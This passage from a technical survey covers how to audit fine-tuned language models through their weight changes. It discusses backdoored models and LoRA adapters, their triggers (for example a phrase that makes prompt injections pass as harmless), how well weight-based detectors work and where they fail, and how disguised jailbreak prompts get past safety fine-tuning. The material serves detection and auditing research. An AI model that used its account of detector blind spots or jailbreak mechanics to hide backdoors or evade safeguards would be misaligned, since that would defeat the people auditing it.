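Here a is the activation and u is a unit-length output direction of ΔW. The formula removes everything along u, including the base model's contribution. If the base model has an activation of 3 along u and fine-tuning adds 2, steering gives 0, not 3. When the behaviour disappears, the cause could be the loss of the fine-tuned part, the base part, or both. Replacing the component along u with the base model's own value avoids this problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this with the average activation difference.

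Khilar's edits show that a good average result can hide failures in individual models. In 17 backdoored models, Khilar edited the early layers so that they no longer responded to the direction of the word that an earlier version of the search had recovered. Average attack success fell from 100 to 14 percent. In two models, the search had picked the wrong word, "phase" from a decoy and "capital" from the questions themselves. In the other 15, attack success fell to about 2 percent. The averages imply that the backdoor survived in both of the two models, and that editing out "capital" left that model unable to answer almost any ordinary question.

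This edit works even though restoring all the scanned weights does not, probably because it stops the early layers from processing the word at all, including through weights that were already in the base model, rather than undoing the fine-tuning. Deleting the word from the prompt works about as well, which fits this explanation. The edit therefore shows that the backdoor depends on the word, but not which fine-tuned weights respond to it.

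In Khilar's controls, editing out a random token also lowered attack success, to 65 percent, so some of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. One round of further training on clean data, a common response to a suspect model, left attack success at 99 percent.

Changing layers that a backdoor wasn't trained into can sometimes break it. In another experiment, Khilar kept the first 13 layers at their base values while training the backdoor into the later ones. Adding the weight changes from an unrelated clean fine-tune to those 13 layers broke the backdoor in four of eight models by Khilar's count. Random noise of the same size broke none. So if a behaviour disappears when an auditor swaps in other weights, the weights that were replaced may have had nothing to do with producing it.

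### Locating a behaviour and editing it

Khilar compares these results to a known gap between locating a fact in a model and editing it. A common way to locate a fact is causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 percent. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1 percent. The researcher then copies internal vectors from the clean run into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and records how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most probability seem to carry the fact.

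In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts this way in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They then replaced each fact with a false one at various layers using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP writing matrix. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the edits achieved 99 percent of the possible improvement on average, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, but tracing added at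 most about three percentage points to the variation explained.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They tested only short factual prompts in English, on two fairly small models. But in any audit, the place where a model carries some information may not be the best place to change it.

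#### Edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch asked whether a successful edit is evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. They started from earlier work that had identified the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at these heads made the model more truthful. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads was much less effective, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

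Wang and Veitch then trained a rank-one adapter restricted to each set of heads, to find the best possible edit for that set. With this stronger edit, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and the chosen ones did about as well as an adapter on all the heads. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the full adapter, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

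The first comparison mostly showed where a weak edit happens to work. An auditor who changes a model's behaviour by editing a suspicious direction should also try equally well-tuned edits to random directions. If those also work, the auditor has learned little about the suspicious direction.

#### When location does matter

Location may still matter despite these results. For *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues built models in which they knew where certain facts were stored. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset, divided the people into six groups, and let the training text about each group change only a random 5 percent of the eligible weights, chosen for that group. Then they tried to remove the details of half the groups with existing unlearning methods.

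Each method was scored on whether it had changed the right weights. The score was how often a randomly chosen weight from the correct set ranked above one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance. The best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model, although it had almost stopped the model from giving the addresses. A method given the true locations scored 0.915.

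The difference between the methods appeared when Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the models on other people's details and asked again for the removed ones. The method that used the facts' known locations leaked the least for email addresses, but the best ordinary method worked equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The facts were easier to locate than usual because training had confined them to known weights.

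A behaviour can disappear from a model's answers while the weights that produce it stay in place. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests one way this could happen. If an edit blocks the step that extracts a fact for the answer, the fact may still be in the residual stream, where an attacker could extract it by another route. The paper therefore proposes editing the earlier step that looks up the fact. One clean answer after a repair doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. An auditor should also test paraphrases and other tasks that use the same information, and test again after some further training.

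### When the weights that matter haven't changed

All these tests start from something that stands out in ΔW. But fine-tuning can alter a behaviour by sending different inputs to weights that it barely changes.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. Each of their 24,576 pairs contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same sentence. After training, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

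Before training, the researchers had identified MLP hidden units that promote toxic words. In the notation used earlier, such a unit adds b·σ(a·h) to the residual stream, where a is its row in the reading matrix, b is its column in the writing matrix, and σ is the activation function. After DPO, a and b had hardly changed, with cosine similarities to the originals above 0.99, but h had shifted so that the toxic units were much less active.

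For example, suppose a·h is 2 in the base model and fine-tuning shifts h so that a·h falls to 0.1. The unit then writes almost nothing, even though its own weights are the same. This change comes from the inherited term, W·Δh. An auditor who compared the toxic units' weights would find almost no change, and restoring them to their base values would have almost no effect. Comparing the units' activations on toxic prompts would show the drop.

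Lee and colleagues multiplied the reading rows of seven of the units by ten, which in the example would raise a·h from 0.1 to 1. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss in general language modelling. This showed that the units could still produce toxic output.

#### Why the direction of a weight change can mislead

The shift in h came from small changes to many writing columns in earlier layers. Surprisingly, most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the shift they helped produce.

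A change to an inactive unit's writing column can have the reverse effect on the unit's contribution because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives slightly negative values for many inactive units instead of zero. Suppose a unit has an activation of −0.1 and fine-tuning changes its writing column by 0.2 in some direction. The unit's contribution changes by −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02, or 0.02 in the opposite direction.

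An auditor who decoded the change in the column would find the right subject but could get its effect backwards. Reading each singular vector with both signs, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do, ensures that the words appear in one of the lists, but the auditor still needs the unit's activation on real text to tell whether the model now says them more or less.

#### How much the toxic units explain

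In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the analysis on four models and disputed part of the explanation. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of selected units to the average values those units have after DPO. If lower activations in the toxic units explain the drop in toxicity, this change alone should reproduce most of that drop.

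The table gives toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the GPT-2 figures don't match theirs.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Before DPO, with 256 toxic units set to post-DPO values | Before DPO, with four groups of units set to post-DPO values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
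| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic units account for 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and between 2.5 and 16.5 percent in the other models. Yang and colleagues then selected every unit whose contribution to toxicity had fallen. They sorted these units into four groups by whether a unit's output points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Together, the four groups nearly matched DPO's reduction in two models and exceeded it in the other two.

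The groups probably beat DPO because Yang and colleagues left out the units that write more toxicity after DPO, which are about half of all units. The result shows that small shifts across the MLPs are enough to explain the reduction in toxicity, but it doesn't show that all the selected units are needed.

Multiplying seven rows by ten shows that the toxic units can still be made to produce toxic text. It doesn't show that DPO works mainly by reducing their activation, and the newer paper's test suggests that DPO doesn't work that way. Wang and Veitch's warning also applies here, since a strong enough edit can produce a behaviour from parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly used.

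The newer test holds each unit at one average value for every prompt and token, so it measures how much the units contribute overall. An auditor can't use it to tell when they contribute.

### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it is meant to affect some inputs and not others. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how it does this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. Separating the inputs is difficult because a single word rarely makes a request unsafe. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not.

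They built an artificial language with the same property, in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on, and only some combinations are unsafe. They trained small transformers on it and applied three kinds of safety fine-tuning: training on preferred answers, DPO and unlearning. They then ran similar tests on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

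In their account, all three methods make small changes to the MLP weights that push unsafe inputs towards the null space, the set of inputs for which a matrix outputs zero. For a simple example, let the base matrix leave a two-coordinate input unchanged, and let fine-tuning add a ΔW that cancels the second coordinate:

- A safe input of (1, 0) still gives (1, 0), because ΔW does nothing to it.
- An unsafe input of (0, 1) gives (0, 0), because ΔW cancels it completely.
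- A disguised unsafe input of (0.95, 0.3) gives (0.95, 0), which is close to what the base matrix would have produced.

Jain and colleagues use the third case to explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A jailbreak may add a harmless instruction, such as to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or put the request in a language or format that the safety training didn't cover. The activations it produces then resemble those of safe inputs, so the weight change barely affects them.

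ΔW is the same for all three inputs. An auditor who tested only plainly worded requests would find a strong, selective change and might conclude that it acts on every unsafe request.

#### Whether safety has directions of its own

A safety change may act mainly on unsafe inputs, but Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue against treating its strongest directions as the model's safety mechanism in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted base weights from aligned weights in five Llama and Qwen models, took the top singular directions of the difference, and tested what those directions do in later fine-tuning.

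In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along the top directions. These parts had more effect than parts of the same size along random directions, making the maths model better at maths and the harmful model more harmful. Any update along the top directions seems to have a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do.

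Another experiment used a training mixture with 20 percent harmful examples. Removing the top directions from the update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced maths accuracy faster. An auditor who checked only harmful requests after removing a direction could mistake general damage for the removal of a specific behaviour. Every removal test should therefore include ordinary tasks and random directions of the same size.

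Ponkshe and colleagues also found that safe and harmful prompts use overlapping regions of activation space. This is compatible with the separate clusters in Jain and colleagues' results if the overlap is in the directions the prompts use, rather than in their positions along those directions. Suppose safe prompts have activations near 5 along some direction and harmful ones near −5. A comparison of directions would show complete overlap, yet a threshold at zero would separate the two groups perfectly. A ReLU unit that takes the activation along this direction as input would output a positive value for safe prompts and zero for harmful ones.

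To find out when a safety change takes effect, an auditor needs to know both the direction and each input's position along it, v·z. The auditor can write the same harmful request plainly, in another language, and with a harmless instruction attached, then record v·z and the model's answer for each version. If v·z drops on the disguised versions and the refusals stop, the drop is a likely explanation for the failure. The auditor can test this by raising v·z on those versions and checking whether the refusals return.

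## Judging changes spread over many small updates

Every test in the previous section starts from something that stands out, such as a word, a direction or a matrix. But fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour through hundreds of small updates, none of which stands out.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with two matrices that write to the residual stream. Fine-tuning has made its answers more flattering by adding 0.005 along the same residual-stream direction in each of the 200 matrices. Each matrix also has an unrelated change of about 0.05 along that direction, positive in some matrices and negative in others. The total of the flattery changes grows in proportion to the number of matrices. The unrelated changes partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of that number.

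| Matrices added together | Flattery | Unrelated changes (typical total) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

An auditor who ranks directions by strength looks at one matrix at a time, and in each matrix the flattery change is a tenth the size of the noise. Keeping only the top four or top twenty directions would probably discard the change in all 200 matrices. Restoring a single matrix to its base values wouldn't reveal it either, because the total effect would only fall from 1 to 0.995.

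An auditor who knew the direction could add up the 200 contributions from the weights. Searching for the direction would be harder, because about 8 percent of unrelated directions would have a ratio of at least 1.4 by chance. If the auditor tried one direction for each of 50,000 tokens, the search would produce about 4,000 false candidates.

Activation comparison has an advantage here because the residual stream already contains the sum. On one text, the auditor would measure 1 plus or minus about 0.7. If the unrelated part varies independently from text to text, averaging over 100 texts shrinks it to about 0.07 and leaves the flattery at 1. Averaging works only if the texts bring out the flattery, and it doesn't remove unrelated changes that act the same way on every text.

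### How real updates are distributed

Even a rank-8 adapter can spread a behaviour over many small updates, because it has eight pairs of directions per matrix, or 1,600 across 200 matrices. How a full fine-tune distributes its changes depends on the kind of training.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The paper counts DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.

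The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. In the four models checked, the average ΔW had more than 99 percent of the highest possible rank. A sparse change can still have full rank, as when every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes and nothing else does, which alters only one entry in 4,096. If those entries all change by the same amount, the change is equally strong in every direction.

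#### The effect of rounding

Part of this sparsity comes from how models store their weights. The usual format, bfloat16, cannot represent a change much smaller than the weight divided by 256, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). A weight of 0.5 therefore stays the same unless an update is about 0.002 or larger. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) so that more updates crossed this threshold, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

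The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the test for equality. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can miss real changes to very small weights. Zhu and colleagues used a test that scales with the size of the weight, and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged. They got 53.8 percent for DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, got 77.4 percent for the same model using the fixed threshold.

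An auditor doesn't need to recover updates that rounding erased, because they aren't in the released model. But low-precision training can also add noise to ΔW, and noise alone can give a matrix full rank, so a high-rank ΔW is weak evidence that a behaviour depends on many directions.

#### The strongest direction and the tail

Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the weights that make up the base matrix's strongest directions, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. An auditor who checks only those directions could miss much of what reinforcement learning changed.

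Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's ΔW (its first pair of singular vectors), scaled it up to the size of the whole ΔW, and added it to the base model. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the result had on average 99 percent of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs) needed many more directions.

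The scaling weakens this argument for ranking by strength. Suppose ΔW has one singular value of 1 and 400 of 0.2. Its squared size is 1 + 400 × 0.04 = 17, so the top pair accounts for 6 percent. Scaling that pair up to the full size of ΔW multiplies it by about 4.1. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found this kind of pattern in real models, with almost all of the squared size in a long tail of weak directions. They note that without scaling, the top pair would be too small to have an effect. The experiment therefore shows that the top direction points the right way, but not that it produces the improvement at its actual strength.

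The tail may also matter for other behaviour. When Ye and colleagues replaced the full change with the enlarged top pair, four of the five models scored about four points lower on a safety benchmark and about three points lower on general knowledge. The fifth model improved on both, but its training also included supervised fine-tuning.

One of the four models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 73.2 on safety with the top pair alone and 77.4 with the full change. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen scored 78.3. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tail preserves abilities outside reasoning, but the experiment doesn't rule out that enlarging the top pair lowered the score instead.

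*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of keeping and removing the top directions in models that control robots. In one model, keeping only the top four directions of each matrix in a group of modules preserved nearly all of the group's gains. On five of six benchmarks, removing those four made the model perform worse than it had before training. So an auditor who examines the top directions after reinforcement learning has a good chance of finding what the training was for, but is more likely to miss side effects.

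#### No fixed place to look

In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) measured how strongly each weight in a base model affects the probabilities of the model's own answers, then trained only the weights with the strongest effect. Training the top 0.1 percent recovered 85 percent of the improvement from full reinforcement learning, and training the top 5 percent recovered 99 percent.

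*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports that training a randomly chosen 1 percent of the weights matched full training in three models, and that random subsets with almost no overlap all worked. Zhang and colleagues found that random subsets did much worse than subsets of sensitive weights of the same size, so the two results conflict on how much the choice of weights matters. Both show that training can produce much the same improvement without changing most of the weights. An auditor therefore can't make a short list of weights that a given behaviour has to use.

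### Deleting most of the weight difference

Deleting most of a change is another way to see how thinly it is spread. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes DARE, a method that deletes a random share p of the entries in ΔW and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). According to *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024), DARE can remove 90 or even 99 percent of the entries without hurting performance.

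This is possible because a matrix's output is a sum of many contributions. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, DARE leaves the expected sum unchanged and adds a random error of typical size

√( p/(1 − p) · (c₁² + c₂² + …) )

Suppose 10,000 entries contribute 0.0001 each, for a total of 1. If DARE deletes 90 percent of them at random and rescales the rest to compensate, the total is off by about 0.03. Deleting 99 percent gives an error of about 0.1. But if a single entry contributes the whole 1, deleting 90 percent gives a total of 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. Performance that survives DARE must therefore depend on many entries. It may still depend on few directions, since even a single pair of singular vectors usually involves every entry in the matrix.

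Keeping the largest entries often works less well than keeping random ones, especially when few remain. Rescaling the largest entries makes the results worse. With only the largest 30 percent kept, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.70 on school maths problems without rescaling and 0.37 with it.

For example, three entries of 5 and seven of 1 add up to 22. The three largest add up to 15, and dividing by 0.3, the fraction of entries kept, gives 50, more than twice the correct total. Without rescaling, the result is too small because it leaves out the seven small entries. An auditor who treats small entries as noise underestimates the total in the same way.

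*DARE the Extreme* (2024) reports that DARE fails when the deletion rate is very high or the weight changes are large.

*BitDelta* (2024) keeps every entry in the weight-difference matrix but reduces it to its sign, a single bit, and uses one scale for the whole matrix. Once the scales were adjusted to match the fine-tuned models' outputs, the compressed models scored within one or two points of the fine-tuned models on maths and truthfulness tests. The pattern of signs therefore contains most of what these tests measure, even though every entry in a matrix now has the same size.

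These experiments measured general performance. They don't show whether a rare backdoor would survive the same treatment, so an auditor should examine the full weight difference rather than a compressed copy.

### Political text in OLMo's training data

Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of OLMo 7B gives a possible example of a change too diffuse to find. They sampled 3,000 examples from OLMo's public data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, had a language model sort them by topic, and compared the topics with the directions they had found.

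| Topic | Share of sampled training data | Directions with a matching description |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Midjourney prompts | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |

Political text was at least thirteen times as common as Midjourney prompts, yet no direction had a political description. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. They cite OLMo, which solved only 8.5 percent of a set of school maths problems despite all its maths training, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 80.6 percent.

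They may be right, especially if OLMo's base model already wrote about politics in much the same way. But the maths score measures only the finished model, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed OLMo's maths, and it doesn't measure anything about politics.

Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed how OLMo writes about politics, but through many weak directions. Midjourney prompts have a rigid format, so their error signals probably push the weights the same way each time. Political questions cover many subjects and call for different answers, so their error signals would partly cancel. What remained could easily fall outside the top 20 directions per matrix. The short, coarse descriptions of the directions could also have missed the change.

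An auditor could tell these explanations apart by running OLMo and its base on varied political questions. If the two models' answers and token scores hardly differ, Zhong and Raghunathan's explanation is probably correct. If they differ consistently, the top directions missed a real change. The top directions might also miss a backdoor that makes up a small share of the training data, and nobody has measured how small that share has to be.

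### Screening adapters with summary statistics

Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, too many for an auditor to examine one by one. Some researchers therefore reduce each adapter to a few numbers and look for unusual values. This could show which adapters deserve a closer look, though it doesn't reveal what they do.

#### Concentrated changes

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, studied adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters. They took the four attention matrices in one layer and computed five statistics for each ΔW:

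- the largest singular value, s₁
- the overall size, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries
- the concentration, s₁/(s₁ + s₂ + …)
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. Three equal values have a concentration of 0.33 and an entropy of 1.10.

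A simple classifier was trained for each of the three base models on the resulting 20 numbers, using 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. Each classifier sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones without a mistake. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, an earlier version that covered only Llama, reports 97 percent accuracy.

The detector needs labelled examples of poisoned adapters and relies on new backdoors resembling them. Each poisoned adapter used one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:", and the researchers assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector.

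A method that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 6 percent. On a site with 100,000 clean adapters, that could mean 6,000 false alarms.

#### Unusually large changes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. The poisoned adapters called an injection harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle computed

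‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

which is the typical size of an entry. The standard deviation of these 196 numbers was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 1.00, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Concentration was one of the better single statistics for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, but it did little better than chance for Lelle. Overall size was their weakest statistic and Lelle's best. This is probably because Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, so a small increase in size stood out. The clean adapters in the other study were trained on eight datasets, and the task probably affected their size more than poisoning did. An auditor screening a public site would also be comparing adapters trained on different tasks.

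Lelle's threshold is also less reliable than an AUC of 1.00 suggests. It is the highest value among four clean adapters, so a fifth from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding it. The threshold depends on the adapter's rank, and the one for rank 16 missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

#### The fall at seven billion parameters

When Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65. None of the other statistics did better than 0.70. The random seed, which controls an adapter's starting values and the order of its training data, now affected the statistic more than poisoning did:

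| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from poisoning | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |

The backdoors were no weaker, and planting them in the larger model took fewer poisoned examples. A detector that ran the adapters with a set of possible trigger phrases still worked.

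Khilar cites this drop and also quotes the 2026 final report of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors. According to the report, weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" and works best on smaller models with reference sets.

Lelle's result covers only single statistics, one task and four clean adapters per model size. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20 statistics and had hundreds of labelled examples, but tested no model larger than about three billion parameters. Their detector might work better than single statistics at seven billion, though the TrojAI conclusion is a reason to doubt it.

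Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with several clean ones for the same base model, or using the sizes of different kinds of matrices together instead of reducing them to one number. Both methods require the auditor to train clean adapters for every base model, and probably for every rank.

### Comparing whole updates with known traits

Summary statistics ignore which way the weights moved. An auditor who suspects a particular trait can use that information by joining all the entries of all the ΔW's into one long vector, Δ, and comparing it with a vector w for the trait:

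similarity = (Δ·w) / (‖Δ‖ ‖w‖)

To make w for flattery, the auditor fine-tunes one copy of the base model on flattering answers and another on blunt ones, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. Changes common to both copies, such as those from learning the answer format, cancel out.

The similarity between Δ and w combines weak evidence from every entry. Suppose the trait's part of Δ is a tenth of the size of the noise in every entry, as in the flattery example. The similarity is then about 0.1, however many entries there are. Two unrelated vectors with n entries typically have a similarity of about 1/√n. With 200 entries that is 0.07, so 0.1 is unremarkable, but with 20,000 entries it is 0.007, and 0.1 is 14 times the chance level. Noise in w lowers the similarity, and two fine-tunes of one base may resemble each other for unrelated reasons. The auditor should therefore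 take the normal range from clean fine-tunes, not random vectors.

The main drawback is the need for two extra fine-tunes for every trait and base model. The auditor also has to think of the trait first, and the result is a single number that doesn't show when the trait appears.

A low similarity is also poor evidence that the trait is absent. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models that different teams had trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on maths, and found that the updates in each pair were nearly perpendicular in every layer. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that separate runs from one base tend to change overlapping sets of weights. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights but have a similarity of zero. Comparing a maths vector made from one of these models with the other model's update could therefore fail to detect the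 maths training.

A trait vector and a backdoor may not use the same weights, even if subtracting the vector suppresses the backdoor. Khilar subtracted a vector for unconditional agreement with the user from 17 backdoored models. Attack success fell from 100 to 3 percent, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 87 to 67 percent. The subtraction could have worked by making the models disagree with users in general.

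### Pooling evidence across layers

An auditor who doesn't know in advance which trait to look for can still score every token at several places in the network and combine the scores. How to combine them depends on whether the change is concentrated or spread out.

Suppose the auditor scores 49,152 tokens at ten sites, and the scores of ordinary tokens follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. One trigger token scores 6 at a single site and 0 at the others. Another scores 1.5 at all ten. The auditor can rank tokens by their highest score or by the sum of their scores:

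| Trigger token | Ordinary tokens that beat it on highest score | Ordinary tokens that beat it on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 at one site | Almost certainly none | About 1,400 |
| 1.5 at every site | About 24,500 | Probably none |

Both rankings take little compute, but using both gives the auditor more candidates to test. Real sites also aren't independent, and in Khilar's search, using the highest score worked better than rules that rewarded agreement between sites.

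The highest score can miss the trigger. In all eight models that Khilar trained with a penalty on the early response to the trigger, the trigger no longer came first overall, but it still ranked first at one or more sites. An auditor could list the top token from each site, which would give up to ten candidates instead of one. Khilar points out that this list would need its own test for false alarms.

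None of these rankings would find the flattery, because a word that scores only 0.1 at each site falls near the middle of every list. The auditor would have to add up the effects, with their signs, before ranking anything. For a candidate output direction u, that means computing

u·ΔW₁z̄₁ + u·ΔW₂z̄₂ + … + u·ΔW₂₀₀z̄₂₀₀

where each z̄ is the average vector that enters that matrix in the base model. This sum adds up only the local terms of the average activation difference. It requires text to compute the averages, and a rare trigger would hardly affect it.
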